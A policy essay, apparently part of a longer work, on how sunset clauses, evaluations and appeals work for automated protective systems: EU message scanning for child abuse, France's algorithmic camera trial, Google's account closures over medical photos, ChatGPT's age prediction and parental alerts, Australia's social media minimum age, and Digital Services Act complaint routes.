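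At a second reading in the European Parliament, inaction has the opposite effect to inaction under a sunset clause. If MEPs take no decision within the time limit, the law passes in the Council's wording, according to the Parliament's guide to the procedure. To reject or amend the text, they need an absolute majority, which is more than half of all members, not just those who vote.

The official threshold on 9 July was 360, according to the European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse online* (2026). It would have been 361 if all 720 seats had been filled, but one seems to have been vacant. HowTheyVote.eu's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of the ePrivacy Directive* accounts for only 719 members in an earlier vote on whether to treat the file as urgent.

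| Vote in 2026 | For | Against | Abstained | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March: extend the old exemption | 228 | 311 | 92 | Failed, so the exemption lapsed |
| 9 July: reject the Council's text | 314 | 276 | 17 | Failed, 46 votes short of 360 |
| 9 July: reject the text after amendments | 276 | 286 | 30 | Failed, with more votes against than for |

Under the rule that applied in March, the 314 votes would have been enough to reject the text. Another 112 members did not vote. If they had all voted and split in the same proportions as their colleagues, about 372 members would have voted to reject it, 12 more than necessary. So the combination of the threshold and the absences probably decided that vote, although nobody can know how the absent members would have voted.

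*The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups that opposed the exemption, blames the conservative European People's Party for the timing. The party used an urgency procedure to bypass the civil liberties committee and hold the vote in the last session before the summer break, when many MEPs are away. But supporters of urgency won that vote fairly under the ordinary rule, by 331 to 304.

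Patrick Breyer, a former MEP for the Pirate Party and a leading opponent of scanning, describes the 314 votes as opposition to the regulation by most of those who voted (*EU Parliament greenlights Chat Control 1.0*, 2026). This is true of the Council's original text but not of the version that passed. Between the two attempts to reject the regulation, MEPs excluded encrypted messages from it, and after that fewer of them wanted to reject it than to keep it.

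The threshold also blocked tighter limits. EDRi reports that MEPs voted 345 to 237 in favour of banning scanning for previously unknown images, and 346 to 254 in favour of banning scanning for grooming. Both bans would have passed easily under the March rule, but they fell 15 and 14 votes short of the 360 needed.

The Council accepted the amended text on 23 July. EUbusiness' *EU Council renews interim measure to detect child sexual abuse online* (2026) attributes this to the need to act quickly and to the law's limited purpose and duration. CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026) notes that governments nevertheless kept their position on the permanent law.

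The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 28 July, according to Europalov's *Kommunikasjonsverndirektivet* (2026), a Norwegian page that tracks EU legislation. It took effect on 31 July, after a gap of 118 days. The final legal text, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), sets the end date at 3 April 2028. It excludes audio and any communication to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Without the words "will be", a company could scan a message on the sender's phone just before encrypting it.

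### What the scanning finds and what it gets wrong

Supporters of the exemption argue that a company's report is often the only way to uncover abuse, since a small child may be unable to tell anyone. Removing the images also spares victims from knowing that strangers are still sharing them. According to EUbusiness, reports of new material have increased more than 200 times in three years, driven by the misuse of AI, and reports of grooming have increased twelvefold. Better detection can account for part of such an increase, so these figures don't show that abuse itself has grown as fast.

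The first gap without an exemption ran from December 2020 to the summer of 2021. Reports concerning the EU fell by 58 per cent in its first 18 weeks, according to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that receives most companies' reports. Facebook's decision to stop scanning messages probably explains much of the drop. It is much harder to estimate how many children police failed to find as a result, because many reports concern old images or repeat earlier ones.

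Before the second gap, Catherine De Bolle, head of the EU police agency Europol, expressed grave concern about losing this evidence, Agence Europe reported in *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*. To check whether she was right, investigators would have to compare the cases they opened and the children they identified during those 118 days with those from the same months in other years.

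The error rate depends on what the software is looking for. To find a known image, it compares a digital fingerprint of each picture with fingerprints from a database of verified abuse material. Hany Farid, who helped develop the most widely used method, has put its rate of false matches at about one in 50 billion. Detecting new images or grooming requires a classifier, a program that estimates whether a picture or conversation looks like abuse. If a classifier flagged one innocent picture in 1,000, it would produce 100,000 false alarms for every 100 million innocent pictures. This difference in error rates is a good reason to treat the two methods differently, as MEPs tried to in March.

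Germany's federal police received 205,728 reports from the American centre in 2024 and judged that 99,375 of them, about 48 per cent, did not concern a crime under German law. This is better evidence of how much lawful material reaches the police than of how often the software makes a mistake, because a scanner can correctly match an image that is legal in Germany. The figure, which opponents cite as evidence that the scanning is unreliable, also covers public posts and stored files as well as private messages.

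The exemption required companies to report their error rates each year and governments to count the children identified and the offenders convicted. But when the Commission reviewed the results in December 2023, it found that companies had measured different things and many governments had sent incomplete data. It saw no sign that the exemption was disproportionate, but could not reach a firm conclusion. The EU renewed the exemption a few months later.

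The 2026 regulation requires companies to use a standard form, which should make their figures easier to compare. A person must also confirm any new image or suspected grooming before a company reports it, and companies may keep flagged material for up to 12 months. But the regulation has no article on what they must do with that material if the exemption expires.

The timetable for the next evaluation leaves legislators little time. The Commission has until the end of January 2028, 18 months from the law's entry into force, to report on whether the exemption is proportionate. Legislators will then have about nine weeks before the exemption expires. Last time, they had 15 weeks from the Commission's proposal to the deadline and still failed to agree.

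### Whether a deadline helps negotiators

The two sides also disagree about the deadline. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, argues in *Why the EU’s temporary law allowing companies to detect child sexual abuse* that legislators should be able to negotiate "without the pressure of a legal gap". Sippel wanted a short extension in 2024 because it would create pressure.

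There is evidence for both. Governments took two years longer than Parliament to agree on a position, which suggests that a distant deadline does little to hurry them. But if companies stop looking for abuse, children are harmed far more than governments. A threat that mainly hurts a third party puts little pressure on negotiators, and politicians may find it hard to carry out.

MEPs did let the law lapse, and they got a concession in return. The Council had refused to change a word of the Commission's proposal in March but accepted the exclusion of encrypted messages in July. It might have conceded this without a lapse, but it had shown no sign of doing so. The lapse left scanning without a legal basis for nearly four months. Child-protection groups and the internet industry had asked MEPs to avoid this in a joint letter (ECLAG and DOT Europe, 2026), calling for a quick extension "without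 weakening its scope".

Repeated renewal also weakens part of the legal case for the exemption. According to the regulation's preamble, permanent, indiscriminate monitoring of everyone's communications interferes with the right to confidentiality. Supporters can defend the exemption as voluntary, limited and temporary, but by April 2028 a measure meant to last three years will have been in force for more than six, even excluding the gap.

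In August 2026 negotiators had still not settled whether the permanent law should require scanning or allow it, or whether companies could scan everyone or only suspects. Largely the same questions had divided them before the exemption expired.

### France's trial of algorithmic cameras

A French law of May 2023 allowed a trial of software to help staff watch the cameras that French law calls "video protection" at large sporting, cultural and recreational events. The trial could run until 31 March 2025, more than six months after the Paris Olympics and Paralympics. The software could alert staff to eight kinds of incident, including fires, abandoned objects, weapons and overcrowding. It could not use facial recognition, and a person had to decide how to respond to each alert.

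The trial's design was close to what Ranchordás recommends. The trial had a limited purpose and an end date, and an independent committee would evaluate it before Parliament decided what to do next. But officials did not wait for the committee's evaluation. In the autumn of 2024 the head of the Paris police, Laurent Nuñez, told MPs he favoured an extension, and the government announced that it wanted to use the method more widely.

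The committee's report, which became public early in 2025, was much less favourable. It found that the software's performance varied greatly with the operator, the type of event and the position of the cameras. The software was most useful for detecting people who entered a closed area or moved in the wrong direction, particularly in stations run by RATP, the Paris transport operator. In these enclosed spaces, a camera can cover a single doorway or corridor, and the rule for raising an alert is simple.

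The software's results on crowd density were uneven. The Paris police often needed to monitor open spaces, where it had trouble counting large crowds. It also had difficulty recognising sudden crowd movements, which are hard to define in advance. It was of little practical use for fires and falls.

The results for abandoned objects were particularly disappointing, because stations lose a lot of time to forgotten luggage. In one set of results from the railways, staff received 270 alerts, of which 62 per cent were false and only 21, about 8 per cent, were useful. In the remaining 80 or so, the software had presumably detected a real object that needed no action, such as a bag whose owner was standing nearby.

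The committee did not recommend for or against renewal, which it considered a political decision. It was right that no error rate can determine how much surveillance people should accept. But legislators had not set a standard for success, so the committee could only describe the results, and Parliament had to interpret them after the government had already announced what it wanted.

The Senate concluded that the evidence justified neither making the trial permanent nor abandoning it. That was a fair reading of the overall results, but the software performed eight tasks, and the evidence was clearer for some than for others. Parliament could have dropped the search for abandoned objects, continued the search for intruders in stations and asked for a better test of crowd density. A single vote on the whole trial made it easier to keep the parts that had failed.

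Parliament first tried to extend the trial to March 2027 by adding an article to a bill on transport security. It passed the bill in March 2025, but opponents referred the law to the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws before they take effect. The trial lapsed on 31 March while the case was pending. On 24 April the Council struck out the extension because it had too little to do with the original bill. It did not rule on whether the software worked or whether an extension would violate anyone's rights.

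The government then put the extension into its bill for the 2030 Winter Olympics, and Parliament revived the trial until the end of 2027. In 2026 Parliament moved the end date again, to 2030, and widened the trial's scope. Legislators had planned a 22-month trial, but it could now run for about seven years, with one gap.

A longer trial could be justified if it answered a question the first one left open, such as whether staff would have noticed the dangers without the software. Evaluators could compare how quickly staff reached people in danger at stations that used the software and at similar stations that did not. Running the same software in more places would produce more alerts, but it wouldn't answer that question.

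### When expiry forces a decision

Both laws lapsed, but not because of their evaluations. The EU law lapsed because legislators disagreed about how much scanning to allow, and the French one because the government had used the wrong bill. So a system can expire or be renewed without anyone having concluded whether it works.

Expiry is most likely to force a real decision when a group with enough votes is prepared to let the power lapse. In March 2026 the majority in the European Parliament was prepared to do that, and its threat was credible because inaction favoured its side. At the second reading, inaction favoured the Council, and the same Parliament won less than most of its voting members wanted. Anyone drafting a sunset clause therefore needs to check whether another procedure can restore the power on easier terms.

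Renewal tends to become routine when it is justified by an unfinished task, because the task may never be finished. The EU renewed its exemption because the permanent law was not ready, and it can give the same reason in 2028 if negotiators still disagree. France renewed its trial because the evidence was inconclusive, and the evidence will stay inconclusive if nobody designs a better test.

Legislators could make this harder by requiring the evaluation a year before the end date and allowing a second renewal only if the questions left open at the first have been answered. They could also divide a system into parts that expire separately. For message scanning, a narrower fallback might work better than a complete lapse. If legislators failed to agree, companies could still match known images, but would have to stop using classifiers on everyone's messages until a new law passed. Supporters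 of broader scanning would still have a reason to negotiate, and opponents could refuse a bad renewal without stopping the most accurate form of detection.

A similar fallback would suit home care. If parliament let the software's authority lapse, Mrs Novak could keep her current hours and nurses could assess new applicants. The department would probably find this slower and more expensive, so it would have a reason to produce good evidence on time, but nobody would have to go without care in the meantime.

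## Complaints when a company does the protecting

OpenAI wrote ChatGPT's restrictions on teenagers and can change them whenever it likes. No legislature voted on them, whereas MEPs had to vote before message scanning could become legal again.

The American right to due process, on which Gerald Gault eventually won his case, limits governments. It usually doesn't bind private companies. A company can close an account without a hearing unless a statute or its terms of service, which it writes itself, require one. A user who thinks the company has misapplied its terms can leave or sue, but suing will often cost more than the account is worth.

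Switching to a competitor is sometimes a good remedy. An adult whom ChatGPT mistakes for a teenager can open a rival chatbot in a minute, and a company that annoys enough adults will lose business. Switching is a much worse remedy for someone locked out of the account that holds his email address, phone number and family photographs.

### The photographs Google flagged

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler had a painful swelling in the groin. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment the next morning. The doctor used them to diagnose the problem and prescribed antibiotics, which cleared it up. The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) identifies the father only as Mark.

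Mark's phone automatically copied the photographs to Google's servers, where a classifier flagged them. Google had developed the classifier in 2018 to find abuse images that nobody had catalogued. A Google moderator would then have reviewed the photographs. Two days after Mark took them, Google disabled his account for "harmful content" that might be illegal. It also reported him to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, as American law requires when a company finds such material.

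Mark had once worked on a similar tool for videos, and expected a human reviewer to clear things up. He filled in an appeal form explaining the infection. Google rejected the appeal a few days later without giving a reason. He lost more than a decade of emails and contacts, and the record of his son's first years. He also lost his phone number, because Google ran his mobile plan. Without the number and the email address, he couldn't receive the security codes for his accounts with other companies.

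Within a week of the photographs, the San Francisco police had obtained warrants for Mark's searches, location history, messages and files. The investigator decided that no crime had occurred. He tried to contact Mark, but Mark's phone number and email address no longer worked, so Mark learned of the investigation by post in December. Mark sent the police report to Google with another appeal, and Google refused again. He decided not to sue because it would probably have cost about $7,000.

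Google told the newspaper that its reviewers had seen no rash or redness in the photographs. They had also found a video from six months earlier of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark didn't remember it, but thought it might show his wife and son one morning. He could no longer check, because the video was in the account that Google had closed.

A father in Houston also lost his Google account, after a paediatrician asked him for similar pictures. The police cleared him once he showed them his messages to the doctor, but Google stood by both decisions. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* reports that neither man recovered his account, although one got back some data that Google had given to the police.

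Google can fairly argue that the police decide whether someone has committed a crime, while its reviewers decide whether a file breaks its rules, which may be stricter than the law. But the photographs in both cases were innocent because a doctor needed them. The law professor Kate Klonick told the newspaper that a photo does not reveal the intentions of the person who took it. If reviewers only look at the picture again on appeal, they are therefore likely to repeat the first mistake.

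### What Google changed

Google changed its appeals process in late 2022, after The New York Times brought it several cases. One concerned a mother in Colorado whose nine-year-old had used her old phone to upload a video of himself dancing naked. *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images* (2023), a post on Michael Tsai's blog, quotes the newspaper's report that she waited four months to get her account back and that Google did not tell her when it was active again. The NZ Herald describes another mother, whose seven-year-old had filmed his bottom on a classmate's dare.

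Under its current rules, Google has a person review all newly identified abuse material before it acts. It may issue a warning or restrict some services instead of disabling the whole account. A user can appeal twice, adding information the second time, and Google closes any later appeals.

This is better than what Mark got, but Google still judges its own decisions, and it doesn't promise in its rules to tell the user which file caused the trouble. In February 2026, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that one user had lost an appeal in ten minutes and still didn't know which files had caused the problem. The user had synced old family pictures, including some from a baptism and a swimming pool. This is one person's unverified account, but if it's accurate, ten minutes was hardly long enough to investigate why someone took a photograph.

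Nobody outside Google can tell how common such mistakes are. The company disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021, and even more in the first half of 2022. If one in 100 of the 2021 closures was wrong, more than 2,700 people lost their accounts by mistake, and few of them would want to discuss it with a newspaper.

### How chatbots guess a user's age

OpenAI uses much weaker evidence to decide who is a teenager. Its software estimates age from the general topics a person discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and the age of the account, and this estimate can override the date of birth they gave. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the version that people classified as under 18 now get. It reduces violent or romantic role play and content about extreme dieting, and it steers students away from finished homework answers.

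If the software moves an adult into this version, she receives an email and a prompt to verify her age. Persona, an outside firm, asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. According to OpenAI, Persona deletes these within seven days and passes on only a date of birth or an age estimate. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age after a successful check, so an adult who doesn't want software to estimate her age from her habits has to show her face or an identity document to another company.

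When the rollout began in January 2026, OpenAI promised that adults placed in the teenage version by mistake would "always have a fast, simple way" to regain full access. By November, according to its help page, only adults whom the software had moved out of the adult version could verify their age at any time. Others had to check whether their account was eligible. Because of a fault in the mobile app, some people saw the option but couldn't use it. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults placed in the teenage version saw the age check as an invasion of privacy.

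The opposite mistake can be harder to correct. If ChatGPT treats a 15-year-old as an adult, her parents can't verify her age for her, according to OpenAI. They have to persuade her to take a check that will leave her with fewer features.

OpenAI acknowledges on its age prediction pages that the software makes mistakes, but doesn't give an error rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* cites a Wall Street Journal finding that the system had at times classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million users under 18 each week, so at that rate about 12 million of them would get the adult version.

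The figure mattered because OpenAI was planning to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Its advisory board had unanimously opposed the idea, and in March 2026 the company postponed it indefinitely. The software may have improved since then. The 12 per cent also covers only one kind of error, and an outsider would need to know how many adults OpenAI restricts by mistake before judging whether the balance between the two errors is reasonable.

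Other companies attach heavier consequences to the same sort of guess. Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s and use its own age model alongside outside tools such as Persona. An adult mistaken for a minor loses the service's main feature. Anthropic requires users of its Claude chatbot to be adults. Its software flags people who say they are younger, and the company disables their accounts if a review confirms this. In December 2025, it said it was developing a way to detect subtler signs that a user is underage. An adult whom Anthropic mistakes for a minor could therefore lose the whole account, and needs an appeal more than someone who loses only violent role play.

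### What chatbots do about distress

In September 2025 OpenAI began moving some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a slower model that reasons before it answers. The switch applies to one message at a time, and ChatGPT will name the model if the user asks. A novelist writing a bleak scene may find the switch irritating but hardly needs a way to appeal it. Anthropic's equivalent is a banner offering crisis helplines, which the user can ignore.

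Alerts to parents are more serious. OpenAI sends them only if a parent and a teenager have linked their accounts. When its software detects possible danger, a small trained team reviews the conversation and may contact the parent by email, text or phone notification. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was adding alerts for eating disorders. The alerts contain limited detail, and parents can't read the conversations.

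OpenAI can correct a wrong age in an afternoon, but it can't recall an alert after sending it to a parent. In most families a false alarm leads to an awkward talk, but a false alarm could do lasting harm to a teenager who is afraid of that parent, and an appeal afterwards wouldn't help her.

The alerts can also fail to arrive. The Youth AI Safety Institute at Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, tested them on accounts linked to a parent. One tester posed as a 13-year-old girl who was harming herself. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that no alert came after conversations of 15 and 30 minutes, or even after an hour about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder. Fowler wants OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until it fixes the problem. The tests don't show how often the alerts fail for real teenagers, but these conversations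 were explicit enough that a parent would expect an alert.

OpenAI now publishes tests of how well its models reply to teenagers on subjects such as self-harm. The tests don't measure the alerts, so a model can pass them while the alert system misses the same conversation.

Referral to the police is the most drastic measure. In August 2025 OpenAI said that its staff could report an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, but that it was not reporting cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy. In September Sam Altman said that if a user under 18 was suicidal, the company would try to reach the parents and, if it couldn't, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm.

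OpenAI's threshold for reporting threats to the police drew criticism after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous June and considered telling the police, but decided the case did not meet its standard. This is a strong argument for a lower threshold. To know how many harmless people a lower threshold would report, though, OpenAI would have to count the other accounts it had banned for similar reasons and find out how many of their owners ever hurt anyone.

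The measures differ most in whether someone can undo a mistake:

| Measure | What triggers it | What people are told | How to correct a mistake | Error rate in the company's own pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google closes an account | An abuse image, confirmed by staff if it is new | That the account is closed and how to appeal | Up to two appeals, in which Google examines the account's data | None |
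| ChatGPT for Teens | An age estimate based on account activity | An email and a prompt | A selfie or identity document, sent to Persona | None |
| ChatGPT switches models | Signs of acute distress | The model's name, if the user asks | Usually unnecessary, since it affects one message | Scores for replies only |
| ChatGPT alerts a parent | Signs of serious danger, reviewed by staff | The parent gets a short notice | Nobody can take the alert back | None |

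### Australia's minimum age for social media

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. The companies themselves work out which users are under 16. They also assess whether the law covers them, as Bluesky and Lemon8 did, according to eSafety's *Platforms restrict access to 4.7 million under-16 accounts across Australia*.

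If a platform mistakenly removes the account of someone who is 16 or older, that person has to ask the platform for a review. Meta, for example, accepts a video selfie or an identity document, which an outside firm, Yoti, checks. Platforms can't make government identification the only option, and they must destroy the information they collect once it has served its purpose. eSafety, the regulator, expects platforms to offer a fair and accessible review, but it mainly supervises their systems rather than deciding individual users' ages.

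A platform that fails to take reasonable steps risks a fine of up to A$49.5 million, but it faces no comparable penalty for removing a 17-year-old. Losing a customer does give it some reason to be careful.

By early March 2026 platforms had removed, deactivated or restricted 5 million accounts, according to the Australian Government. Australia has only about 2 million children aged 10 to 15, so many of these children must have had more than one account, unless many of the accounts belonged to older people. Meta (2026) reported removing access to more than 750,000 Facebook and Instagram accounts by 30 June, about 500,000 of them before the law took effect. On 6 December it put the total at over 1.5 million, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Meta Says Australia Social Media Ban Hit 1.5 Million Teen Accounts* (2026). These totals don't show how many users asked for a review or got their accounts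 back. Euronext reported that when Meta released its June figures, no other platform had published data for the same period.

The regulator, eSafety, has worried mainly about children who keep their accounts. In March 2026, its *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* named Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Its *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026) reports that some platforms had encouraged children who had already given an age under 16 to try an age check anyway. In some cases, children could repeat the same check until it put them at 16 or over.

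Suppose a face scan wrongly passes a 14-year-old 20 per cent of the time. If the attempts were independent, she would have a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five. The real figure would be lower, because the same face tends to get similar results. A limit of one attempt would stop most 14-year-olds, but it would also leave every 17-year-old whom the scan wrongly rejected without a second chance. Requiring a different kind of evidence for the second attempt, such as a bank record or an identity document, would be better because it would help the 17-year-old much more than the 14-year-old.

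On 31 July eSafety published the first results of a two-year study. The law forbids accounts, so account ownership is a more relevant measure than social media use. EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reports that, of 803 children aged 10 to 15, 42.1 per cent had an account on at least one restricted platform in March and April, down from 52.4 per cent just before the law took effect. That drop of about a fifth is real but small compared with the removal of 5 million accounts, perhaps because many of those accounts were duplicates or their owners opened new ones. The News International's *Most Australian teens still active on social media despite ban* (2026) emphasises that more than eight in ten were still using social media three months after the law took effect, but a child can watch some videos without an account.

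In August the regulator was considering taking platforms to court. Legal challenges to the minimum age itself were due for hearing in November.

### Complaint routes under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people a right to complain, which a company can't remove through its terms. Article 20 applies when an online platform removes or hides someone's content, or suspends their account, because of illegal material or a breach of the platform's rules. The platform must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months afterwards, and it can't rely on software alone to decide them. Small companies are mostly exempt.

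Article 21 lets the user take the complaint to an independent dispute body certified by a national regulator. The body should normally decide within 90 days. It charges the user little or nothing, and the platform pays the fees if the user wins. However, the platform doesn't have to follow the decision.

According to the European Commission, users challenged about 165 million decisions through platforms' own systems in roughly the law's first two years, and platforms reversed about 30 per cent of them, or nearly 50 million. In the first half of 2025 the independent bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of those they closed.

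Platforms therefore rejected about 115 million complaints in two years, an average of about 29 million every six months. The independent bodies saw roughly one case for every 16,000 complaints the platforms rejected. This comparison is crude because the two counts cover different platforms and periods, but the independent bodies' share would be tiny even if the ratio were far off.

Reversal rates also need careful interpretation. Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, reported in 2025 that it had overturned more than three-quarters of the over 1,500 decisions it counted. Some of these reversals were default rulings, issued because the platform had not sent the disputed content. A default ruling shows that the platform didn't defend its decision, which does not necessarily mean the decision was wrong.

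Neither article would clearly have helped Mark if he had lived in the EU. The Act defines an online platform as a service that stores information and spreads it to the public at the user's request, and a private photo backup doesn't spread anything to the public. Article 17 also covers storage services, so Google would have had to give him a statement of reasons, but he would probably have had no right to take the dispute to an independent body. The two articles would more likely have helped the Colorado mother, because her son's video was on YouTube.

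Chatbots mostly fall outside the two articles for the same reason, since a conversation with ChatGPT is normally private. Even if the Commission treated ChatGPT's search function as a search engine under the Act, Articles 20 and 21 would not apply, because they cover only online platforms. An adult in the EU whom ChatGPT misclassified as a teenager would rely mainly on data protection law. She could ask OpenAI to correct her age and complain to a regulator if it refused. It's less clear that she could use the right to human intervention, because losing access to romantic role play may not affect her significantly enough for that right to apply.

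Companies can also set up independent reviews voluntarily. Meta created the Oversight Board, which works somewhat like a court and publishes reasoned opinions on content decisions. Abiri accepts that such procedures can make a company's decisions less arbitrary, but he argues that they can't justify the company's having so much power. The Digital Services Act partly addresses this objection, because elected legislators wrote the complaint procedure, but platforms still write most of the rules about what people may post.

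### The case for acting quickly

Child-safety groups argue that a company which waits for proof may leave a child with an abuser. Google's classifier can find a victim whom no one was looking for. Fallon McNulty, who manages the American centre's reporting line, called Google's reports to the centre "an example of the system working as it should". In 2021 the centre alerted authorities to more than 4,260 potential new victims. That total includes the two fathers' sons, so not all of the children were victims. But the police could clear an innocent family, whereas they could never have rescued a child they didn't know about.

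OpenAI makes a similar argument for alerting parents. When it introduced the alerts in 2025, it accepted that some would be false alarms but thought that was better than staying silent. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that would be 1.2 million people a week, and the company can't interview each of them first.

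These are good reasons to take a first step on weak evidence, especially if the step is mild or temporary, but they don't justify refusing to reconsider it. By the time Mark sent Google the police report, the photographs were at least ten months old and the investigation had ended, so a careful second review would not have delayed help to any child.

Reviewing appeals need not have required many staff. If one in ten of the 270,000 users whose accounts Google disabled in 2021 had appealed, and each appeal had taken an hour, the work would have occupied about 15 full-time reviewers for a year. They would have had to look at distressing material, and some would have restored an abuser's account by mistake.

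Google could also have limited the harm without deciding who was right. Jason Scott, a digital archivist, thinks the law should make companies return people's data even when they close an account for rule violations. A company can't lawfully return an image of child abuse, but it could withhold the disputed files and release the emails, contacts and phone number. Mark could then at least have taken the investigator's call.
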